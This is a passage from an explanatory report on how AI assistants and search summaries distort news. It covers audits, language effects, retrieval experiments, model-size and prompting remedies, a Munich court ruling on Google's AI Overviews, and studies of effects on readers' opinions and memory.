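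Between the two audits, the chatbots gained web search, which exposed them to unreliable pages. But they also stopped declining questions, which they had done 31 percent of the time in 2024. If the 18 percent for that year is a share of all questions, about 26 percent of the answers they gave were false. On that reading, the share of answers that were false rose from about 26 to 35 percent, roughly half the increase in the headline figures.

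Test results also depend on when the test is run. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, its audits test claims in the month when they are spreading, and models begin to cite corrections as these appear. An unchanged model might therefore answer the same question better a few months later, because its search would have better pages to find.

### The language and location of the user

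In late May 2025, two broadcasters asked AI assistants whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT's French answer to Radio-Canada was that he had started one "targeting mainly Canada and Mexico". Perplexity's Dutch answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that the trade war was "mainly aimed at the European Union". The EBU's report cites these answers as an example of different users getting different "facts".

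Each answer may have been faithful to its sources. Canadian journalists naturally concentrate on tariffs against Canada, and Belgian journalists on those against the EU. Both answers turned this local emphasis into a claim about Trump's main target. The resulting slant is toward the reader's own country rather than toward the left or the right.

The pair can't show what caused the difference, because the broadcasters used different assistants and languages, and each asked for its own reporting. Finding the cause would require changing one of these at a time, for example by asking ChatGPT the same question in French and Dutch without naming a broadcaster, then repeating both requests with each broadcaster named.

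The language of a question affects which sources an assistant finds. In the February 2026 test, the six systems answered 79 percent of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other five languages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. For Russian questions, English Wikipedia and The Guardian together received 5.4 percent of the citations, while RBC, the most-cited Russian-language outlet, received 2.2 percent. Yang describes a similar pattern in a study of Microsoft Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. The study found that Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in all five languages tested.

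Some of the Hindi gap may come from the test itself. Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. The BBC's Hindi service also publishes more local stories, which the models did worse on in every language. Still, an assistant that answers a question about Indian politics from English-language pages may give an Indian reader an outsider's view of a local dispute. Nobody seems to have measured whether this favours one Indian party over another.

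### Separating the two causes

The clearest way to separate the effect of source selection from that of the writing is to have the same model answer the same questions with its own search and with a fixed set of articles. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*. They tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, ahead of the country's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining. The system, built on Google's Gemini models, answered 287 questions twice, once using only about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once searching the web.

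Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers. They objected to at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35 percent), usually because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the service's own articles much less often, and only for being out of date. The web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and its most widely used news source.

The web-search version answered more of the questions, since the service's articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often didn't cover recent events. Answers that addressed the question were of similar quality in both versions. Fluent, relevant web-search answers were no more likely than the others to have sound sources, so a reader could not have detected the poor sources from the writing.

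The experiment shows that changing the sources can leave the quality of the writing almost unchanged. It doesn't show how much of any political slant comes from the search, because the experts judged whether sources were trustworthy, not which side of the referendum they helped. The fixed articles also weren't a balanced set, and they differed from the web pages in age, authorship and coverage as well as in any political lean.

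To separate slant in the search from slant in the writing, researchers would need to have the assistant answer each question twice, once from a fixed set of equally strong articles on both sides of the dispute and once from pages it finds itself. They would save those pages and have the same raters judge the lean of the pages, the fixed articles and both answers. If the answer based on the fixed set leaned, the writing would be responsible. If that answer was balanced but the other leaned as far as the pages the assistant had found, the search would be responsible. Repeating the test with opposite premises and in several languages would show how much the user's question changes the search and the writing.

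The main practical difficulty is finding out what the assistant read, because its citations are an unreliable guide. When VRT asked why Trump had renamed the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The others included a 2012 article about mumps and one about first-class train seats. In the February 2026 test, Gemini's citations were often redirect links that hid the page's address from the researchers' software. An outside researcher can fully control the fixed set of sources, but would need the companies' records to know everything the assistant's own search supplied.

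<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the NPR and NewsGuard test of August 2026 is left out. The researcher's note records that the tool refused NPR's article as "not to be used" and barred looking for it elsewhere, and the page supplied (S1) is a copy of that article. The Nature study on Chinese and English prompts is left out too, because it appeared only there. If you clear the article for use, both can be added under "The wording of the question" and "The language and location of the user". The pages held no tests of Chinese models on news. -->

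## Whether better models, instructions or legal liability reduce the distortion

What would reduce the distortion depends on what causes it. If old pages and guesses cause most of it, better search and more careful models should reduce the errors and any lean they introduce. If a political lean comes from the training text or from human ratings, a more capable model could get more facts right and still lean as far as before, until its developer changes the training. Compression also limits what a better model can do. It might choose more wisely what to keep, but it would still have to leave out most of a 900-word article about Calder Bay's rent cap to summarize it in 60 words.

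### Newer models and larger models

Factual accuracy has probably improved. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent between the BBC's two rounds of testing, and by February 2026 the best assistants answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions about same-day news correctly. Political lean has not clearly decreased. In Forum AI's 2026 test, ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors, but its neutrality failures were the most one-sided. That test compared different companies' models at one time, so finding out whether accuracy and lean change separately would require repeating it on successive versions of one model.

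The counts by Peters and Chin-Yee come closer, because they cover two successive versions from each of two developers. ChatGPT-4.5 broadened the claims in medical abstracts about half as often as ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so somewhat more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A newer version may therefore overstate claims less often, but not in every case.

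*When Bigger Isn't Better* tests size instead of age. It compares small and large versions of the same models on sets of articles from the left, centre and right. Besides the two measures of political balance, it reports three others:

- the share of the summary's sentences that are neutral in tone
- the share of the people, places and organizations named in the articles that also appear in the summary
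- the distance between the articles' attitude toward the two most frequently mentioned names and the summary's attitude toward them

The table compares the mid-sized version that the researchers preferred in each family with the largest.

| Measure (better direction) | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between political sides (lower) | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
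| Distance from the articles' political mix (lower) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Neutral sentences (higher) | 49% | 45% | 44% | 42% | 41% | 53% |
| Names kept (higher) | 10.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Distance in attitude toward names (lower) | 0.287 | 0.296 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.297 |

The mid-sized version did better in 12 of the 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. The classifier used for the first two rows may be unreliable on summaries, but the mid-sized version also did better in all three families on the last two rows, which don't depend on it. Length may explain part of the result for names, since Qwen's largest model wrote shorter summaries than its smaller models and so had less room for them.

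These results count against the idea that size alone removes distortion. But the tests covered only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the next commercial model, which may differ from the last in its training text, human ratings and search system as well as its size.

### Asking a model to be fair

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried four additions to a plain request for a summary:

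- an instruction to separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives
- a persona, in which the model reads that it is an unbiased summarizer
- a structured list of steps, such as identifying each side and summarizing one-sided articles in proportion
- a reference prompt that names each article's publisher and its political leaning, and tells the model to keep the articles' emphasis and attitudes

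The structured list gave the most consistent results on the mid-sized models, while the effects of the other three varied with the model and the measure. The reference prompt produced the largest gains in neutral tone, but its summaries shared fewer words with the articles. The published size of that decrease is doubtful because, for seven Llama and Qwen models, the main measure of shared words drops by exactly 0.038 under each of four orderings of the articles. Twenty-eight separate measurements would normally vary, and the paper doesn't explain why these did not.

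All four prompts led summaries in every family to drop more of the names in the articles, an effect that the prompts' wording would not suggest. A summary of the Calder Bay vote might treat "supporters" and "opponents" more evenly but no longer name Varga and Keele.

Attitudes toward named people and groups hardly changed under any prompt. If most of the articles criticize Varga but the model's summary describes her neutrally, asking for fairness might bring in more of the landlords' arguments without changing how the summary describes her. Huang and colleagues suspect that models store such attitudes too deeply for a prompt to change, but they did not test this. The measure may also be too coarse to show an improvement, because it uses only two names per event and depends on a sentiment classifier that makes mistakes. All 13 models scored between 0.28 and 0.34 on it before any prompt was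 added.

The researchers also tried having models write several summaries and picking the fairest. The largest model in each model family compared the summaries from all the versions in pairs, and the one with the most wins was used. For Llama, this narrowed the gap between political sides and left the other scores about the same. Qwen's scores barely changed. Gemma's summaries came closer to the articles' political mix but got worse on most other measures.

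The results may be weak partly because the judge's instructions conflicted. It had to reward both equal coverage of all viewpoints and coverage in proportion to the sources, and no summary can fully do both when the sources are unbalanced. A judge also can't choose a fair summary if none of the candidates is fair.

### Summarizing each third separately

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, 15 for summaries and three for fact-checking, on three small models. Some of the summary remedies changed the prompt, while others split or reordered the text or changed how the model picked each word.

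The method that they call Weighted Summaries targets the tendency to favour the opening of a text. It has three steps:

1. Cut the text into a beginning, a middle and an end of equal length.
2. Have the model summarize each part separately, with about a third of the total length for each.
3. Join the three short summaries.

For the Courier's 900-word article, the model would get 300 words at a time and summarize each part in about 20 words. If Keele's reply and the study's caution about two cities appear only in the last third, they no longer share a word limit with the vote and the mayor's quotation. But the method gives a final third of background as much space as an opening third of news, and the model writes about each part without having seen the others.

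With Llama-3-8B on the CNN and NPR interviews, the method improved coverage as intended. The summaries' average similarity to the middle of the interview rose from 0.834 to 0.866, and to the end from 0.828 to 0.855. But similarity to the opening also rose, and in some summaries it rose the most, so the share of summaries that were much closer to the opening than to the middle increased from 4 to 9 percent. The share of summaries in which the tone changed also rose, from 21.9 to 26.6 percent.

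The full results for the interviews are less encouraging than the paper's conclusion that targeted remedies can work. In all three models, all 15 methods increased the share of summaries that favoured the opening. The ten methods that went beyond the prompt also made changes of tone more frequent in every model. The best result came from a simple prompt telling the model to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment, which reduced changes of tone by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, or about 10 interviews in 1,000.

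Part of the deterioration may come from the setup rather than the advice in the prompts. Five quite different prompts all raised Llama-3-8B's share of summaries favouring the opening from 4 percent to between 19 and 20 percent, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the output format they required.

A method can also work on one kind of text and fail on another. Weighted Token Decoding makes a model less likely to choose negative words as it writes. It reduced Llama-3-8B's changes of tone from 14.5 to 13.6 percent on product reviews but raised them from 21.9 to 24.9 percent on news interviews. News often has to be negative, so a model that avoids words such as "killed" or "failed" would soften accurate reports of bad events.

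### Training for neutral wording

Developers can also build neutrality into a model's training. *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes NeutraSum, which starts from BART, an older language model. NeutraSum learns from sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same story, each set paired with a summary by an expert.

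During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. NeutraSum's main loss is lower when the model's summary matches the expert's. Another, called the Equal-Distance Loss, uses separate collections of left-leaning and right-leaning articles:

loss = |similarity to left-leaning articles − similarity to right-leaning articles|

If a summary scores 0.70 for similarity to the left-leaning articles and 0.60 for similarity to the right-leaning ones, the loss is 0.10. If both scores are 0.65, the loss is zero. It is also zero if both are 0.10, as they might be for an off-topic summary, so the main loss is needed to keep the model on the subject. A third loss trains the model to write in a style closer to the experts' and less like that of the partisan articles.

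The researchers chose this approach because they found that partisan articles differ in emotional wording. They scored words for pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. Left-leaning articles averaged 7.52 for intensity, right-leaning ones 7.42 and centrist ones 7.29. Only the difference between left and centre was statistically significant. After training, NeutraSum's summaries scored lower for emotional bias than those of the other models tested.

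This shows that training can change wording, much as Pastorino and Moosavi found that training on BBC summaries reduced framing. It is weaker evidence that training can produce political balance. A summary that calmly reports the mayor's argument and omits the landlords' would score well on a measure of emotional wording. The equal-distance rule might catch the omission, but it applies to averages over groups of texts, so two summaries that lean in opposite directions could offset each other.

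### When a neutral summary misreports its source

Neutral wording can itself distort. Suppose the landlords' newsletter in Calder Bay writes, "The council's reckless cap will stop this city building the homes it needs." A neutral rewrite might be, "The council's cap could affect new construction." This is a fair sentence about the cap, but it doesn't tell readers that the newsletter opposes the policy. Removing the newsletter's slant makes the rewrite more favorable to the tenants than the source was.

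This trade-off may appear in Huang and colleagues' results. The three models with the most neutral sentences, Qwen 72B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B, also departed furthest from the articles' political mix, in the same order, with distances of 0.59, 0.54 and 0.52. The other ten models scored between 0.41 and 0.51. The pattern is worth checking, but with 13 models and a doubtful political classifier, it does not prove that neutral tone causes the departure.

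The summarization system NeutraSum aims to remove partisan wording, while P^3SUM, which Liu, Feng and colleagues built in 2023, aims to keep an article's political stance. A browser summarizing an open article should keep the writer's stance, but an assistant asked what a council decided should not adopt the stance of the articles it draws on.

A summary can often convey a source's opinion without adopting it by attributing it, as in "The landlords' newsletter calls the cap reckless and predicts that building will stop." This keeps the slant and shows the reader whose it is. A measure of neutral wording would still give this sentence a lower score for "reckless", so a developer who trained a model only to score well on that measure would teach it to leave the word out.

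### Standards from broadcasters and developers

The broadcasters' *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* emphasizes attribution more than neutral tone. Its four criteria for a good answer are accuracy, context, sourcing and a clear line between fact and opinion, which largely match the audit's. An answer should also convey how certain each claim is.

The toolkit then lists 38 kinds of failure. Some are false statements, as when Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy was banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it. Others are errors of nuance, as when a ChatGPT answer for Spain's RTVE described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking experience, though the source had suggested that he lacked preparation. The list also covers partisan sources and answers that change too easily with the wording of the question.

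Developers could turn these criteria into tests, which is one of the toolkit's stated purposes, but no company has to use them. The criteria also apply to one answer at a time, and an answer that omits a viewpoint fails regardless of which side it omits. To find a slant, a developer would also have to record which side each answer left out.

Anthropic says that it trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, but most of Claude's neutrality failures in Forum AI's test leaned left. Either the training fell short or Forum AI's judge was using a different definition of neutrality. Equal depth is also a standard for answering questions. A model that applied it to a summary of a one-sided article would have to add arguments that the article doesn't contain.

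### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

Courts, unlike toolkits, can force a company to act. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I issued a preliminary injunction against Google over false statements in its AI Overviews. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the case concerned a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. In January, someone searched for the name of the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested.

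The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices, including subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. One of its sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers, and none of the linked pages connected them to those companies.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for a linked page only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply that rule, for several reasons:

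- The overview summarized and evaluated the results in its own words and structure.
- It made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Google controls the software and can compare an overview with its sources.
- The victims could not sue the linked websites, because those had never made the claims.

The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google also argued that readers could check the linked sources. The court replied that a chance to check does not excuse a false statement, and that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to verify each one. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

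Google faces a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. By the hearing, its overviews had changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. The court still saw a risk of repetition because the overviews vary and Google had not given a binding promise.

Google was set to appeal the Munich ruling, So (2026) reported on 15 June in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google compared the overviews' occasional mistakes to those of ordinary search results and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". Days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court also ruled on AI search results, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). SKW Schwarz, a German law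 firm, compares the Munich judgment with a second German decision and finds that the courts took different approaches, but in both, a provider lost most of its special protection if the output counted as its own statement.

### Why the law reaches false claims more easily than slant

The Munich judgment also shows the limits of liability. Under German law, people and companies must usually tolerate true statements about themselves, even harmful ones. Opinions have wider protection than factual claims because nobody can prove them true or false. The court did ban the opinion that the publishers used dubious practices, but mainly because it rested on a false connection to other companies. The court also gave Google's interest in free expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it.

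The court refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way. The first overview had ended with a warning about a known scam that sold subscriptions this way, but the court found no such statement about the publishers. It held that readers might at most draw that conclusion. A court can ban a claim made "between the lines" only if the claim is factual and the text forces it on the reader. Otherwise, writers would have to foresee and reject every possible inference.

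Most of the slant that researchers have measured is on the protected side of this line. If an overview falsely stated that Tom Keele had bribed a councillor, he could probably sue. If it instead quoted the mayor, omitted Keele's reply and reported the 22 percent rise in rents but not the possible fall in construction, every sentence would be true and Keele would have little to challenge. The opponents of the cap as a group would have even less, because the publishers could sue only as companies the overview had identified.

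Legal liability could change the slant. A company that fears lawsuits has a reason to soften accusations, including accurate ones, against anyone likely to sue. That would reduce false claims but favour people and businesses with good lawyers, whatever their politics.

<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the pages held no published work by developers on political even-handedness, so that part of the remit rests on Anthropic's statement and Forum AI's results, both already in the report. They also held no outcome of Google's appeal and no details of the Berlin ruling. The Munich judgment dates from 28 May 2026, not June. -->

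## Whether the distortion changes what readers believe

Most of the slant in news summaries is legal, so its importance depends on how it affects readers. Even a small slant can shift average opinion, while much larger random errors may not.

### A small push in one direction

Suppose Calder Bay's rent cap goes to a regional referendum with a million voters. Each voter has a score for the cap, and those above 50 vote for it. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25, so the vote would be a tie. Just before voting, everyone reads one AI summary and absorbs its error in full.

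In the first version of the story, the errors raise half of the voters' scores by 10 points and lower the other half's by 10. In the second, every summary raises its reader's score by 1 point.

| | Large errors in both directions | Small error in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | 0 | 1 point up |
| Voters who change sides | about 155,000 | about 16,000 |
| Vote for the cap | 50% | 51.6% |

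The large errors change almost ten times as many votes as the small error, but the result is still a tie. With the small error, the cap passes by about 32,000 votes.

The example assumes that nobody reads anything else, that the effect lasts until the vote and that opinion starts out evenly divided. If the average score were 60, the cap would get 65.5 percent of the vote without errors and 64.4 percent with the large errors in both directions. More voters would be just above 50 than just below it, so more would switch from yes to no than from no to yes. Such errors can therefore help the losing side slightly, even when they leave average opinion unchanged.

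### The harm from errors that cancel out

If 155,000 people vote differently because of a mistake, that is a serious harm even if it doesn't change the election result. Many errors also affect private decisions, where one person's mistake doesn't offset another's. A smoker who believes Gemini's false claim about the health service's advice on vaping may go on smoking.

Undirected errors could also reduce trust. If readers know that some summaries are wrong but can't tell which, they have a reason to doubt the accurate ones too. In a 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, 24 percent of people who got news from chatbots found it easy to determine what was true. About half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

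Readers may also blame the news outlet that a summary names. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 British adults in April and May 2025, reports that people hold media brands directly responsible for AI in news, even though 63 percent look to government and independent regulators to govern it. But the survey was about the media's own use of AI, so it doesn't show who readers blame when a chatbot misquotes the BBC.

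The University of Oxford reports that 37 percent of people in a 2026 survey trusted the news, the lowest level in ten years. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, and trust fell in 29 of them. AI summaries are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, since few people in the survey used chatbots for news. The summaries may plausibly harm trust, but this survey doesn't establish that they do.

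### How many people read the summaries

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 10 percent of people internationally now use chatbots for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025, but only 1 percent call them their main source. Growth came mostly from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use for news did not rise in Britain or the United States.

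Seventeen percent of people in the youngest age group use chatbots for news, compared with 5 percent in the oldest. The share is 18 percent among the heaviest news consumers and 7 percent among people who get news once a day. It is also above average among people on the far left (16 percent) and far right (15 percent). Many of these users get a lot of news elsewhere, so they can compare a slanted answer with other accounts of the same event.

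About half of U.S. adults use chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). But Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* (2025) found that only 9 percent of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and 75 percent never did.

Search summaries reach far more people. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) drew on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60 percent of them said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30 percent said they didn't and 10 percent weren't sure. Among those under 30, 72 percent said they read them.

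The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable. Pew's question covered searches on any subject and set no minimum frequency, so a person who once read a summary about baking bread would count. Still, a slant in search summaries could reach many people who would never ask a chatbot about politics.

### Whether readers notice

The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of people who use chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17 percent of people who don't and 20 percent overall. Using a chatbot may increase trust in it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them.

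In October 2025, the Center for News, Technology, and Innovation (CNTI), a research organization, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States who followed the news and used chatbots at least weekly. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization*, published in January 2026, reports that many of the Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral aggregators with little bias. Across both countries, some interviewees worried about bias in chatbots, while others were convinced that chatbots were less biased than other sources. Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in another set of 20 interviews also described AI platforms as less biased.

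CNTI's interviewees usually took a linked source as proof that an answer was accurate, and rarely felt the need to open it. If they considered the source credible, they considered the chatbot's account of it credible too. Mistakes did not stop them from using chatbots, and they were more forgiving of wrong answers than of the faults they saw in news media.

They checked an answer mainly when it contradicted what they already believed or when the stakes were high, as with a question about their legal rights. This suggests that readers are least likely to check a summary when its slant is slight or matches their own politics. A supporter of the rent cap who read a summary that left out the landlords' reply would have little reason to look for it.

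Chatbot users seem to check sources somewhat more often in the Reuters Institute's figures. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4 percent of all respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Those who clicked were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to do so to verify the news. But people may overstate how often they click. CNTI watched its interviewees use chatbots on a shared screen, which is better evidence of behaviour, though from far fewer people.

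Readers who opened the link could catch only some distortions. They could discover that a quotation was invented or a caveat left out. But if the search had found only the landlords' newsletter, the source would match the summary and readers would still have just one side.

### A wrong summary and the memory of an event

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (September 2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno tested whether a false detail in a summary can change what people remember seeing. The study used short animated videos, not news.

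The technology blog SmarterArticles (2026) describes the design in *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*. Two clips showed a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. They differed mainly in that one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each made five summaries of each clip, 20 in total. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6 percent of the central details, a figure The National also reports, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

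In the second part, people watched one of the clips. They came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, and answered 12 two-choice questions about the video. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6 percent of those who had read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one. Their memory was otherwise good, since 96.6 percent knew whether the scene took place by day or at night.

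Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that researchers told participants the text came from either an AI or a human transcriber, and that the AI label did not significantly reduce the influence of the false detail.

The models in the study made the omissions themselves, but the researchers put the wrong sign into the misleading summaries, as Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* confirms. The memory test therefore shows how a planted error affects people, not how often models cause false memories. The 38.8-point gap also combines two effects, because the accurate summary could remind people of the right sign while the misleading one steered them to the wrong one. A group whose summary did not mention the sign would have separated these effects.

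The rate of omissions probably doesn't apply to news articles, since describing a video is a different task from condensing a text. In the browser summaries that Xia and colleagues collected, the article fully supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted only 2.5 percent. The memory result may be more relevant, because news readers usually haven't seen the event themselves and so have even less to check a false detail against. But a road sign has no political slant, so the experiment is better evidence that errors create false beliefs than that slant changes political opinions.

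### One-sided summaries in search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on opinions. In it, 2,004 people viewed mock search results on four debated health issues. Some saw an AI summary emphasizing benefits, some saw one emphasizing harms, and a control group saw no summary. The researchers then asked participants about their attitudes to the issue, their intended behaviour and their support for related policies.

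The table gives the results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.25 is a small effect. At that size, a random person from the group with the higher average would outscore a random person from the other group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

| Effect compared with no summary (Cohen's d) | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
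|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Both summaries changed attitudes in the expected direction, but only the summary of harms clearly changed intentions and support for policies. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly in a direct test, so these results don't prove that harms are more persuasive.

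Position had a smaller effect. Summaries of harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle (d = 0.17), but position made no significant difference for summaries of benefits. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue and on those who trusted AI more. If the same is true of political news, search summaries may influence a typical reader more than chatbots do, because people who get news from chatbots tend to be well informed already.

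The researchers slanted these summaries deliberately and compared each one with a page that had no summary. They did not test a balanced summary. The results therefore measure the effect of adding a one-sided summary to the page, which is probably larger than the effect of a slight slant in a summary that readers would see anyway.

### The closest test of ordinary summaries

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, came closer to testing ordinary slant, though with history instead of news. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or GPT-4o's, which had a default, deliberately liberal or deliberately conservative framing. All the summaries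 were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
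| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries shifted readers' opinions roughly half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did. This is the best evidence that a model's ordinary slant can change opinions without false statements or any attempt to persuade.

The evidence is still fragile. When the researchers split the participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. The study also used only two events, although further analysis found that GPT-4o tended to frame similar events in a liberal way too. The comparison with Wikipedia can't show which text was closer to neutral.

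### Experiments with rewritten news

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, had language models rewrite real political news articles to be balanced or one-sided, and neutral or extreme in tone. About 180 people each read one of the four versions, and another 45 read the original. Extreme wording caused more negative emotion and made the articles seem less trustworthy. Readers saw even balanced articles as biased when the wording was extreme, perhaps because it made the opposing side's arguments more noticeable.

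The study measured agreement as well as trust, but with only about 45 people in each group. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.6 or more. It would usually miss an effect the size of the one Shu and colleagues found.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested the opposite change, using AI to soften partisan headlines from the opinion pages of MSNBC, a left-leaning broadcaster, for conservative readers. Softening single words had no detectable effect on how conservatives perceived the news. Readers rated fuller rewrites by OpenAI's o3-mini as less biased, at 59.4 on average instead of 63.1. The ratings were of the headlines and not of political opinions, but they suggest that one loaded word may matter less than researchers who count such words assume.

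A shopping experiment produced a larger effect. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. That figure is a difference in percentage points, since MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that 84 percent of those who read the summaries would buy the product, compared with 52 percent of those who read the originals. The study had 70 participants, and the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones. Most news summaries don't reverse their source like this, and people probably change their minds more easily about buying a headlamp than about abortion.

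### From one reading to public opinion

No published experiment seems to have measured people's political opinions after they read default news summaries. How long the effects last is also unknown. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions only straight after each summary, and Xu and colleagues' results appear to come from a single session.

The effect of AI summaries on the Calder Bay referendum would depend heavily on how many voters read them. Suppose the summaries move readers toward the cap by 0.14 standard deviations, as GPT-4o's default summaries did toward liberal opinions, and the effect lasts until the vote. If all one million voters read one, the cap would get 55.6 percent. If only 10 percent did, the share of people who use chatbots for news each week, it would get 50.6 percent, about 5,600 more votes than without the summaries.

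Slanted summaries may be much rarer than this assumes. In the browser study, 94.7 percent of neutral articles received neutral summaries. If only one summary in 20 leaned, always toward the cap, and each of those 100,000 readers saw one, the change would fall to about 280 votes. But people who use these tools read many summaries. After 20, the average reader would have seen one that leaned, and the total would be back to about 5,600 votes.

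Whether small effects add up in this way is an open question. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, calls its effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* but says they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for factual information. The effects could also fade within days, or other news could counteract them.

Measuring how slanted summaries affect readers' beliefs would take far more people than most of these experiments had. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 800 people in each of two groups. An effect of 0.05, which might be more realistic for a slight lean in a news summary, requires about 6,300 in each, and more if some drop out before a follow-up.

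<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the BBC and Ipsos audience study of 2025 named in the remit is left out, because the researcher's tool marked it as not to be used. The Ipsos survey cited here is a different one. The memory study is told from press accounts, since the paper itself was not among the pages. -->
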